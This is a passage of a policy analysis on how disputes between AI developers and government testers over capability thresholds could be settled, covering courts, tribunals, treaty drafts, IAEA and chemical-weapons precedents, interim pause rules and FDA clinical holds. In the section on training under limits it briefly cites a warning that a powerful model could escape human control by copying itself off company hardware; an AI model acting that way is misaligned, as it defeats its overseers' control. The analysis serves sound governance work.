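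These powers took effect on August 2, 2026. When the EU amended the Act's timetable that year, it postponed requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but did not change this date. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have ordered any measures under Article 93.

The Commission's powers fit a dispute about release much better than one about training. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the restrictions in Article 93 concern the model's availability. The Commission might argue that reducing a systemic risk requires changes to how a company develops its next model. Its legal case would be much weaker if it ordered an American company to stop training a model that nobody in Europe could yet use.

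### Testers without legal powers

The findings of the UK's AISI are not legally binding, though it has more experience of testing frontier models than most public bodies. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute gives it the power to demand a model, delay a release or stop training, so Anthropic was free to leave it out of the tests of Mythos 5.1. If AISI found that a model had crossed a threshold, a minister would need some other legal power to act on the finding.

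A developer that disagreed with AISI would have no tribunal to appeal to. British courts can review the decisions of public bodies, but an advisory test report does not change anyone's legal rights, so the developer would have little reason to want an appeal. Its main concern would be its reputation, which it could defend by publishing its own results.

CAISI is in a similar position in the United States. It belongs to NIST, which sets technical standards and is not a regulator. Its objections to Anthropic's proposed safeguards mattered in June because the Commerce Department had already restricted the models and could keep them offline. Roll Call notes that a Senate bill would give the centre a legal basis, but its testing standards would still be voluntary.

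AISI's lack of enforcement power has some advantages. Developers may share more with a tester that cannot punish them, and AISI can publish an uncertain finding without worrying that the finding will shut down a company. If a government made AISI's findings binding, it would need to give developers a right to see the evidence and appeal. AISI might then spend more time defending its old tests and less time designing new ones.

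### Expert agencies or courts?

An agency can act much faster than a court. Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June, and even the FRONTIER Act's relatively careful procedure could produce an order on the first day. The EU's General Court often takes more than a year to decide a case, by which time the disputed checkpoint would be several generations old. The FRONTIER Act requires judges to expedite the case and set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit, but it sets no deadline for a ruling.

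Agencies also have better access to technical skill than courts do. They can hire people who know how to elicit a model's abilities, and they can run a new test when the old one looks faulty. A judge usually relies on what the parties submit. Judges can appoint their own experts, but an expert who understands frontier models and has no ties to either side would be as hard to find as members for a panel.

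American and European courts deal with this problem by giving agencies some leeway on technical questions. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could overturn a final order if it was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or unlawful, but not merely because the judge would have reached a different finding. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 65 attempts at a set of cyber tasks. An agency that set the threshold at 33 successes would let training continue, while a more cautious agency that set it at 27 would stop it. A court could uphold either choice as reasonable, so the agency's choice would usually settle close cases.

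Judges have more influence over the meaning of a statute's words. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that courts must interpret statutes themselves and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading. If Congress put a phrase like "significant help" into a law, judges would make the final decision on its meaning. If Congress told an agency to define the threshold, the agency would have more freedom. This division suits threshold disputes quite well, because judges are better qualified to interpret a rule than to decide whether a test harness was good enough.

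Courts are more independent than the Commerce Department. US federal judges have life tenure, while the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will. An administration might be tempted to stop a company it dislikes, or to clear a national favourite that is competing with China. Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon when Commerce restricted its models, which made it harder for outsiders to trust that the decision rested on the evidence alone. But judges often defer to the government on national security, especially when the evidence is secret, so their independence may matter less here than in other fields.

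Courts are also more likely to review false alarms than missed threshold crossings. A developer that has to stop training will sue if it thinks the agency's finding is a false alarm. If the agency misses a real crossing, the developer has no reason to sue, and members of the public would struggle to show the specific injury that American courts require.

Court review could reduce false alarms but increase missed crossings. Suppose an agency examines 100 models that have crossed a threshold and 100 that have not, and gets 10 wrong in each group. Every developer told to stop goes to court, which overturns 6 of the 10 false alarms but also, by mistake, 9 of the 90 correct halts. False alarms fall from 10 to 4, while missed crossings rise from 10 to 19. If a missed crossing is much worse than a false alarm, this review does more harm than good. The example leaves out that review would also give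 the agency a reason to prepare its findings carefully.

A specialist tribunal could combine some of the strengths of agencies and courts. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, which hears challenges to the competition regulator's decisions, normally sits with a legally qualified chair and two other members, who may be economists, accountants or business people. A tribunal for AI could pair a judge with two testing experts and set a deadline for their decision. They would examine the evidence afresh, and ordinary courts would hear appeals only on questions of law. The tribunal could also let an independent public advocate challenge a decision to clear a model, in case the agency had missed that the model crossed a threshold. Congress or Parliament would have to create the tribunal before a dispute began, because neither could pass a law in the time a training run takes.

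## Referring a dispute to an international body

A national tribunal could settle a dispute between a developer and its government, but a dangerous model would also threaten people in other countries, who might want an international body to review the finding. No such body exists as of December 2026. Researchers have drafted treaties that would create one, and the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons contain procedures for similar disputes between states.

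### Why a dispute might go abroad

If a government's testers find that a domestic developer's model has crossed a threshold, ministers may overrule them for fear that a halt would let a foreign rival catch up. The developer won't sue over a decision in its favor, so another country would have to raise the case.

Even an impartial government may accept more risk than the rest of the world would like. Suppose that halting a training run would cost a country $10 billion, and that continuing carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing the world $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the world would be better off with a halt. But if the country would suffer only 15% of the damage, its own expected loss is $7.5 billion. That is less than the cost of halting, so a government that considered only its own citizens would let training continue.

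A developer that distrusts its own government, as Anthropic may have done in June, might also prefer a decision-maker that the government doesn't control.

Other governments can't easily check a finding themselves, as AISI learned in September when it lost early access to new American models. An international body with a legal right of access would depend less on goodwill.

### Two treaty drafts from MIRI

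The most detailed proposals are two versions of a treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, followed in November 2025.

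Both versions mainly limit computing power. States would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and report runs above 10^22 to an international agency before they start. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

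Capability becomes relevant once a permitted run is under way. Under Article IV, the agency can ask for checkpoints. If its monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause until it considers the run safe to continue. A state that discovers a run above the upper limit must stop it, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval. Neither version defines "worrisome", so a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model was below a particular threshold.

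The first version would create a council of 15 states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. It would decide most matters by majority, and no state would have a veto. If the agency did not respond to a reported run within 30 days, the run would count as approved, but the agency could extend the deadline any number of times. The only appeal Article IV provides is for states, against "excessive delays", so neither a company nor its government could challenge a pause order.

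In the second version, the council initially consists of only the United States and China. Both must agree to any new measure, and each can veto the decisions of the agency's technical body. An American developer whose run the technical body had paused could therefore ask Washington to veto the order, but a French or Korean developer's government would have no veto. Every run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and silence no longer counts as approval. Either country could block a run at the start or prevent a pause later.

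Article XI, on disputes, is almost the same in both versions:

1. A state notifies another state of its concern and informs the agency's head and the council.
2. The other state acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and gives an explanation within five days.
3. If this doesn't resolve the matter, the first state can ask the council to decide. The council can call for documents and hold closed technical sessions, and the state can request an inspection.
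4. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can include sabotage and military strikes.

The council has no deadline for its decision. A developer cannot use the procedure, and its government would struggle to use it against a mistaken pause order, because Article XI is written for complaints against another state. The agency issued the order, and it has no duty to reply within five days. In the two-member council, China could not obtain a ruling against the United States unless the United States agreed.

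### A conditional treaty and an atomic agency for AI

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes something closer to a conditional halt. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and test every model above it during development, with access to the model's internal workings. The institutes would have to be convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If they decided that it did, treaty members would have to ensure that development paused.

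This would put most of the burden of proof on the developer, which could make disputes common. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to create evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, so a developer might be unable to prove that a safe model is safe. Their recommendations don't include a way for that developer to appeal.

They also include no rule for cases where two countries' institutes disagree about whether a risk is acceptable. Their review of earlier research suggests that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, and would need to accept each other's results. The home institute's finding would then usually decide the matter, and a government that favoured its own company could still protect it.

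*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a third proposal, an International AI Agency that would set standards for frontier AI and carry out inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear facilities. The agency would start with remote monitoring and try out inspections of data centres later. A related agreement would stop countries that did not comply from importing the most advanced AI chips.

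Losing access to those chips would be a severe penalty for a mistaken finding, but Belfield describes no procedure for a developer or country to dispute a finding. He also thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China. American developers would probably object to a body that could halt their training but not their Chinese competitors'.

### North Korea's plutonium

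The IAEA's dispute with North Korea in 1992 and 1993 resembles a disagreement over a capability test because it began with a measurement. North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in April 1992. In May the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear site to check this claim.

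Plutonium usually contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 about every 14.3 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then works as a clock. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is about

2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

This gives 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Samples from a single operation should give the same date. The IAEA's samples gave several dates, which suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and might have much more than it had declared.

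The samples could not reveal how much. Two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste might have, and Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA's demand to inspect them followed intelligence from other states. The dispute then moved through the IAEA to the Security Council:

- **February 9, 1993:** Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites.
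- **February 25:** The IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states, declared access "essential and urgent".
- **March 12:** North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice.
- **April 1:** The Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council.
- **May 11:** The Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. China, which could have vetoed anything stronger, abstained.

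North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but never allowed the special inspection. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA had detected the discrepancy within months, but it could not force its way into the two sites.

The Board's powers came from North Korea's agreement, which followed a standard text, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 18 of that text lets the Board call on a state to take essential and urgent action without delay, even if the state has already started a formal dispute. Under paragraph 19, the Board can refer a case to the Security Council if it has given the state a reasonable chance to reassure it and still can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. It doesn't have to prove diversion. An AI treaty could similarly let an international body act when the evidence doesn't rule out that a model has crossed a capability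 threshold.

Under paragraph 22, many other disputes go to three arbitrators. Each side names one, and those two choose the third. If a seat is still empty after 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill it. The arbitrators can review disagreements about what the agreement means, but a state cannot take the most urgent safety finding, which the Board makes under paragraph 19, to arbitration.

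### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Under INFCIRC/153, a special inspection needs the state's consent, which North Korea withheld. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes an inspection much harder to block. Under Article IX, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The request goes to the convention's 41-member Executive Council and to the head of its inspectorate, who immediately prepares a team.

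The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the council's members, or 31 of 41, agree within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the state that made the request nor the accused state can take part in the decision.

The inspected state must give inspectors some access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours. The state can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection, so an AI treaty would need other protections, such as testing the model on the developer's hardware while inspectors watch.

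MIRI modelled its challenge inspections on this convention but reversed the voting rule.

| Treaty | What it takes for an inspection to go ahead | Can the accused state block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IAEA safeguards agreement | The state's consent, though the Board can demand urgent access | In practice yes, at the risk of referral to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No vote, unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it | Not legally |
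| MIRI's first version | A majority of the 15-member council | Not legally |
| MIRI's second version | Agreement between the United States and China | Yes, if it is either of those two |

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, despite several public accusations of violations. A request amounts to a formal accusation, and the accuser is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state may also retaliate with a request of its own. An AI treaty could avoid some of these problems by referring disputes automatically whenever two national testers reach opposite findings about the same checkpoint, so that no government has to accuse another of cheating.

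### Who could refer a dispute, and when

Both weapons treaties leave disputes to states and the international agency. If an AI treaty did the same, a developer that contested its own government's finding would need that government to refer the case. The treaty would therefore have to let developers refer cases themselves.

In other fields, companies and individuals can already take disputes to international tribunals. Many investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim directly against the government of the country where it has invested, but these cases often take years, and the treaties seldom help a company against its own government. The Court of Arbitration for Sport hears cases brought directly by athletes, and during the Olympic Games it aims to decide them within 24 hours.

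Other states also need the right to refer a dispute when a government has cleared one of its own companies. They can use it only if they know about the tester's finding, so each national tester would have to report contested findings to the international body, including any that ministers had overruled.

A rival state might abuse this right to slow down a competitor. MIRI would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the council changed the limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its council consider whether a state that abused the procedure should pay some of the cost. An AI treaty could use both methods and, as with re-tests, allow only one referral per checkpoint unless new evidence appeared.

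A good time for referral is after the referee laboratory's re-test, when the parties know the scores but still disagree about what they mean. International courts often require a private party to try all national remedies first, but that could take more than a year. A government might also stall to avoid referral, so other states should be able to refer a case if there is no national decision within, say, two weeks.

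In the North Korean case, 51 days passed between Blix's request and the Board's referral, and another 40 before the Security Council adopted a resolution. The most capable models take months to train, according to Belfield, so a run could be almost finished by then. An AI body would need a deadline for its final decision as well as for the first replies.

### What the body could inspect

The international body needs the frozen checkpoint and the same evidence as a national panel. It seldom needs the training code or data, the material a developer would least like a foreign government to see. MIRI's drafts, however, require states to give the agency the training code and supervised access to the data before a run starts.

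The first version would generally keep information about declared runs inside the agency. The second would give the United States and China everything the technical body receives. Developers in both countries might fear that a referral would reveal their methods to their main competitors, and might avoid one even when they had a strong case.

A better arrangement would keep the model in the developer's country and bring the inspectors to it. In MIRI's drafts, the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, who pass on only what the council needs to know. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors so that the two states would not have to agree on new ones for every dispute.

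### How the body would decide

Experts should judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, since diplomats are poorly placed to interpret a test transcript. But governments are unlikely to give up all control, so a council of states would probably review the experts' finding. The council's voting rule would determine how easily a powerful country could protect its own company.

Suppose the experts find that a model has crossed the threshold, and a council of 15 states reviews the finding. Six members are allies of the developer's country and always vote against a halt. The other nine vote independently, and each has an 80% chance of judging the finding correctly.

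| Rule | Chance that a correct finding stands | Chance that a false alarm stands |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 members must confirm it | 0% | 0% |
| A majority (8 of 15) must confirm it | 44% | Under 0.01% |
| It stands unless three-quarters (12 of 15) reject it | 99.7% | 9% |

If a majority of the council must confirm the finding, eight of the nine impartial members have to support it, so the allies can usually block the finding even when the model is dangerous. Under the rule borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention, they could do so only if six of the nine impartial members misjudged the model. That rule lets more false alarms through, but the council would still reject about nine in ten of them. It is the best of the three rules if missing a crossed threshold is much worse than halting a safe run.

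A voting rule cannot make a powerful country obey. The United States or China could ignore a ruling or leave the treaty, as North Korea threatened to do. MIRI's first version would discourage leaving by requiring a year's notice and making a departing state remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A state willing to break the treaty might also refuse to meet these requirements.

### Whom the decision would bind

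A treaty normally binds states, which then have to control the companies in their territory. If the international body found that a model had crossed a capability threshold, the developer's government would need a national law that let it stop the training. The FRONTIER Act would not always be enough, because it also requires the commerce secretary to find an imminent catastrophic risk.

Another option is to certify countries instead of individual models. Belfield compares his agency with an International AI Organisation proposed by Trager and others, which would check whether each country's regulation met international standards. This would be less intrusive, but it would not settle a dispute about one checkpoint, because a country with excellent rules can still make a mistake about a particular model.

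A government might also order a developer to halt training, and the body might later find that the model had not crossed the threshold. Governments would probably insist on keeping the right to be stricter than the treaty requires, so a developer could win its international case and still be unable to resume training, though the ruling might help it in a national court.

### What exists in December 2026

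Several international bodies and declarations deal with frontier AI, but none appears able to hear a dispute over a capability threshold.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest in expertise. Its members run joint tests and have published guidance on evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it as informal. It has no power to demand a model or settle a disagreement between members, and China was not among its founders. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the network has weakened as the United States withdrew from commitments to joint testing. Some cooperation has survived, since the two countries' institutes evaluated Kimi K3 together in July. The network could supply experts and referee laboratories if governments created a body to use them.

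The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed talks hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on November 9. According to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States and China were not on the list. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that Macron said participants had supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and accountability for developers.

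The Paris Call, as given in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But it does not appear to create a body to decide between conflicting assessments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power.

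Two weeks later, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight. He was speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

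The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants them to build on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country can discuss the subject, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives them shared evidence. Neither of these UN bodies has the job of ruling on a particular company's model.

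The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so companies cannot bring cases there. Without a treaty on capability thresholds, the judges would also have no agreed threshold to apply.

Guterres's deadline for a framework is November 2027, which would be very fast for a treaty with inspections. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on INFCIRC/153.

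## Which finding governs training until the dispute is settled

Even a fast procedure might need a few days for exchanging evidence, a week or more for a re-test and two weeks for a panel, so a developer could train a disputed model for about another month before the dispute is settled. A conditional halt therefore needs an interim rule for whose finding governs training until then. Today the developer's finding governs by default, because no law stops training when a government tester disagrees.

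### Four possible rules

The table assumes that the government tester has found a crossing and the developer has not.

| Interim rule | What happens to training | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The government's finding governs | It stops | The developer's rivals, and any official who wants the company stopped |
| The developer's finding governs | It continues | The developer, which may finish the run before the dispute ends |
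| The more cautious finding governs | It stops | The same people as under the government's finding |
| Training continues under limits | It continues with restrictions | The developer if the limits are loose, its rivals if they are tight |

If training continues during the dispute, the developer gains by drawing out the re-test. If training stops, the developer wants a quick answer, but the government has little reason to hurry. It is therefore most important to hold the developer to the deadlines if training continues, and the government if it stops.

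Following the more cautious finding differs from following the government's only when the developer reports a crossing and the government disagrees.

### When a pause costs less than continuing

A short calculation helps decide whether to pause training. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *C* the harm from a needless pause, and *L* the expected harm from continuing to train during the dispute if the model has crossed it.

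Continuing has an expected cost of *pL*. Pausing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because if the model has crossed, the halt was necessary anyway and the pause wastes nothing. Pausing is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

*L* is the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that another few weeks of training will cause it. A 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $2 trillion gives an *L* of $20 billion.

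The numbers in this example are invented. A 30-day pause costs the developer $20 million a day, so *C* is $0.6 billion; *L* is $20 billion. Before any tests, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is 10%. The government's test detects 80% of models that have crossed (its sensitivity) and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that haven't. The developer's test detects 60% and gives a false alarm for 5%. The two tests' errors are independent. The government's result is positive and the developer's is negative.

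1. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111.
2. A positive government result is 8 times as likely if the model has crossed (0.8 ÷ 0.1). The odds rise to 0.889, a chance of 47%.
3. A negative developer result is only 0.42 times as likely if the model has crossed (0.4 ÷ 0.95). The odds fall to 0.374.
4. The chance *p* is 0.374 ÷ 1.374, or about 27%.

Training should pause, because continuing would have an expected cost of $5.4 billion, compared with $0.44 billion for pausing. The developer is probably right that its model is below the threshold, but a mistake would cost so much that pausing is the better choice whenever the chance of one exceeds about 3% (0.6 ÷ 20.6). The developer's negative result would justify continuing only if its test detected at least about 97% of crossings.

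| Change to the example | *p* | Cut-off | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 2.9% | Pause |
| *L* is $1 billion | 27% | 38% | Continue |
| The initial chance is 1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | Pause, narrowly |
| The tests share as many missed crossings as possible | 19% | 2.9% | Pause |
| The tests share as many false alarms as possible | 42% | 2.9% | Pause |
| Both results are negative, with independent errors | 1.0% | 2.9% | Continue |
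| Both results are negative, with shared missed crossings | 2.5% | 2.9% | Continue, narrowly |

If *p* is 27%, however, continuing training is better when *L* is below about $1.6 billion. *L* could be that low for an early-warning threshold, which a model may cross while the danger is still low, as in METR's review of Anthropic's models.

Tests share errors when, for example, both teams use the same weak harness. Shared errors change *p* but not the decision when the results conflict. They matter more when both results are negative, because the second result adds little reassurance. If *L* were $25 billion, the cut-off would fall to 2.3%, and training should stop even though both sides had cleared the model.

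The initial 10% was already above the cut-off, so with these costs training should have paused until both tests came back negative. A positive result from either side leaves *p* above 20%. In this example, the formula therefore gives the same decisions as following the more cautious finding. Legislators could use the formula in advance to choose an interim rule for each threshold, so that nobody has to argue about *C* and *L* during a dispute.

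### Letting training continue under limits

A full pause is not the only way to reduce the risk. The developer could keep training under four restrictions:

- **No added computing power.** The run keeps its present hardware, so the developer can't rush to finish it before a ruling.
- **Locked checkpoints.** Staff can't release a checkpoint or build another model from it, and the referee keeps a copy of the disputed one.
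- **No internal use.** Nobody uses the model for research or programming, and only testers may run it.
- **Tighter security.** Fewer people have access, the company logs everything they do, and the servers have no internet connection.

Suppose these limits would prevent 80% of the harm, reducing *L* to $4 billion, and would cost $0.1 billion if they proved needless. In the example, their expected cost is 0.27 × 4 + 0.73 × 0.1, or about $1.2 billion, which is much better than unrestricted training but worse than a pause. With these figures, limits are the best choice when *p* is between about 0.6% and 11%. If they prevented 95% of the harm, their expected cost would fall to about $0.35 billion, and they would be better than a pause even when *p* is 27%.

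How much harm the limits prevent depends on the danger. If the main concern is that criminals will use the model to attack networks or make weapons, locking it away prevents most of the harm. The limits work less well if further training is dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before its training is complete, for example by copying itself off the company's hardware. Continued training also makes the model more valuable to a thief. A ban on internal use is also hard to check, since a few researchers could consult the model and leave little trace outside the company's own logs.

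Regulators in other fields already use partial restrictions. The US Food and Drug Administration can halt all or part of a drug trial, according to its *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives would similarly let the commerce secretary restrict one part of a model's development, restrict particular people or purposes, or make a restriction depend on whether the developer has specified safeguards in place. Under a conditional restriction, a developer could resume work by adding the missing safeguards, without proving that the model was below the threshold.

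### Objections to pausing

The decision depends only on whether *L* is above the break-even point, which is $1.6 billion in the example, so the exact value of *L* isn't needed. A 0.2% chance of losing $1 trillion would be enough, but a guaranteed loss of $1 billion, the level of property damage at which the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk begins, would not. Critics of the formula can still fairly object that nobody knows *L*, because estimates of the chance of a catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred and no test will settle which is right. Where estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, an elected legislature should choose the ratio of *L* to *C* and publish it.

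Rivals may keep training while one developer waits. If they would soon cause the same harm anyway, the pause prevents less of it and *L* should be lower. In the example, continuing would be the better choice only if at least about 92% of the harm would happen regardless. A pause could also let a less careful company take the lead, but pausing would still be better if this added less than about $5 billion in expected harm. In a very close race, either figure might be reached. The remedy is to test every developer near the threshold and apply the same rule to all of them, which is difficult when some are in countries outside the agreement.

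Pausing training also leaves the disputed checkpoint on the company's servers, where someone could steal it or employees could use it. If the developer has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a pause can't recall the copies. *L* should therefore include only the harm that a pause would prevent, and the pause should come with locked checkpoints, tighter security and a ban on internal use. Deleting the checkpoint would be a mistake, because the referee needs it for the re-test. The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and operating records.

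False alarms could erode support for the whole system. In ten disputes like the example, about seven of the pauses would be needless. Those seven would cost $4.4 billion in total, and the others would avoid about $54 billion in expected harm. But companies would feel every needless pause, while nobody would see the catastrophes avoided. *C* should therefore include the expected cost of losing support. Suppose each false alarm adds a 5% chance that legislators will repeal a system worth $50 billion. *C* then rises by $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion, and the cut-off rises from about 3% to 13%. A pause would still be justified in the example, but no longer for many weaker findings.

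The most troubling possibility is that a government will use halts to punish a company it dislikes. LawAI, a legal research group, took no position on whether the 18 days of export controls in June were wise, but criticised the government for using improvised powers with "no due process for the affected company". The formula offers little protection against abuse, because its low cut-off lets an official justify a halt with very little evidence. Even if officials had invented their positive result and everyone ignored it, *p* would be 4.5% after the developer's negative test, still above the cut-off. Protection has to come from the procedure, such as a test that the government registers before running it, a neutral referee and an expiry date.

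### How the FDA stops a drug trial

The closest precedent for an interim halt is the clinical hold, an FDA order that delays or suspends a trial of an experimental drug. The main rules are in 21 CFR 312.42, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). For a trial already under way, the procedure is:

1. The FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk.
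2. An official imposes the hold, if necessary by telephone, and briefly explains why.
3. The company stops recruiting patients. Those already in the trial should stop taking the drug unless the FDA allows them to continue for their safety.
4. The FDA sends a written explanation as soon as possible, and within 30 days at the latest.
5. The company answers every issue that the FDA raised and asks it to lift the hold.
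6. The FDA has 30 days to reply in writing, with reasons.

The company can't restart the trial until the FDA gives permission, even if the agency takes longer than 30 days. The company can ask the FDA to reconsider, but the hold remains in force. If all the trials under an application stay on hold for a year, the FDA can make the application inactive.

The FDA can put a drug trial on hold because the company has provided too little information to assess the risk, without having to prove that the drug is dangerous. A similar rule for AI would let a tester stop training if the developer refused access to a checkpoint.

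Relatively senior officials make these decisions. The FDA's *MAPP 6030.1* (2018), an internal manual, gives division directors the power to impose and lift holds and bars them from delegating it. Congress wrote the 30-day deadline for replies into law in 1997, as the FDA (1998) explained when it updated its regulations.

An AI tester could copy most of this procedure, but the timetable is too slow. If the FDA took 30 days to explain a hold, the company took 10 to answer and the FDA took another 30 to reply, the trial would stop for 70 days. The FDA's time to reply also starts only when the company has addressed every issue, so the two sides can argue about whether an answer is complete. A patent may protect a drug company's lead during a delay, but an AI developer could lose its lead within weeks. AI testers also have less excuse for delay, because they can give their reasons as soon as they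 have the test results.

### When a court suspends an order

A developer could also ask a court to suspend the halt while judges review it. In the United States, this kind of suspension is called a stay. The leading case is *Nken v. Holder* (2009), available from FindLaw, in which Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, asked to remain in the country while a court reviewed the order to deport him. The Supreme Court held that judges deciding on a stay should consider four factors:

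- whether the applicant has made a strong showing that they are likely to win;
- whether they will suffer irreparable harm without a stay;
- whether a stay will substantially harm others in the case;
- where the public interest lies.

The first two factors matter most. When the government is the opponent, the last two merge, because the government represents the public. A stay is never automatic, and a mere possibility of winning or of suffering irreparable harm isn't enough to get one.

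Before 1996, filing for review automatically suspended most deportations unless the court decided otherwise. Congress reversed this default, so a deportation order now takes effect unless a court suspends it. Anyone drafting a conditional halt must choose between the same two defaults. If a lawsuit automatically suspended the halt, any developer could resume training just by filing one, and the developer's finding would in effect govern.

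Under the four-factor test, a developer would argue that it can never recover its lost lead. The government could answer that training can resume from the saved checkpoint. In *Nken*, the court reasoned similarly that deportation is not irreparable in itself because people who win their cases can return. But the developer would still have lost time, so it would have the better argument if its rivals were close behind.

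The four factors resemble the formula. Irreparable harm corresponds roughly to *C* and harm to the public to *L*, but the likelihood of winning differs from 1 − *p* because the court decides whether the order is lawful, not whether the model has crossed the threshold. In the example, there is a 73% chance that the model is below the threshold, but the developer could still lose if the government acted reasonably on its evidence. A judge who granted a stay because of that 73% alone would give too little weight to the public interest.

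### Interim rules in proposals for AI

*Compute Thresholds*, which davidad posted on LessWrong in 2023, proposed that government or international inspectors oversee every training run above a certain size. Developers would reserve a fixed share of each run's computing budget for this oversight. Inspectors could pause a run at any time if they saw evidence that the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer could appeal for permission to continue. The inspectors' finding would therefore govern until the appeal was decided. The proposal doesn't specify who would hear the appeal or set a deadline, so a developer might wait indefinitely.

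Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that longer pauses in training require approval from more senior people. Any technical employee could stop a training run, as any Toyota factory worker can stop the production line. The employee might have to justify the pause in a report within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the project's board within several more hours. Training would resume only after the technical team had presented the board with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. An employee could use pauses for sabotage, but she thinks requiring senior approval after the first hour would reduce that risk. She wrote this for a project run by the US government, where one board controls everything. In a dispute between a private developer and a government tester, a neutral referee would have to take the board's place.

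The bills in Congress would also put the government's decision into effect before a dispute is settled. A FRONTIER Act order would take effect when the developer received it, and the commerce secretary could issue a provisional one before completing a technical assessment. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger passed, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, asking the homeland security secretary to reconsider an order would not suspend it, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

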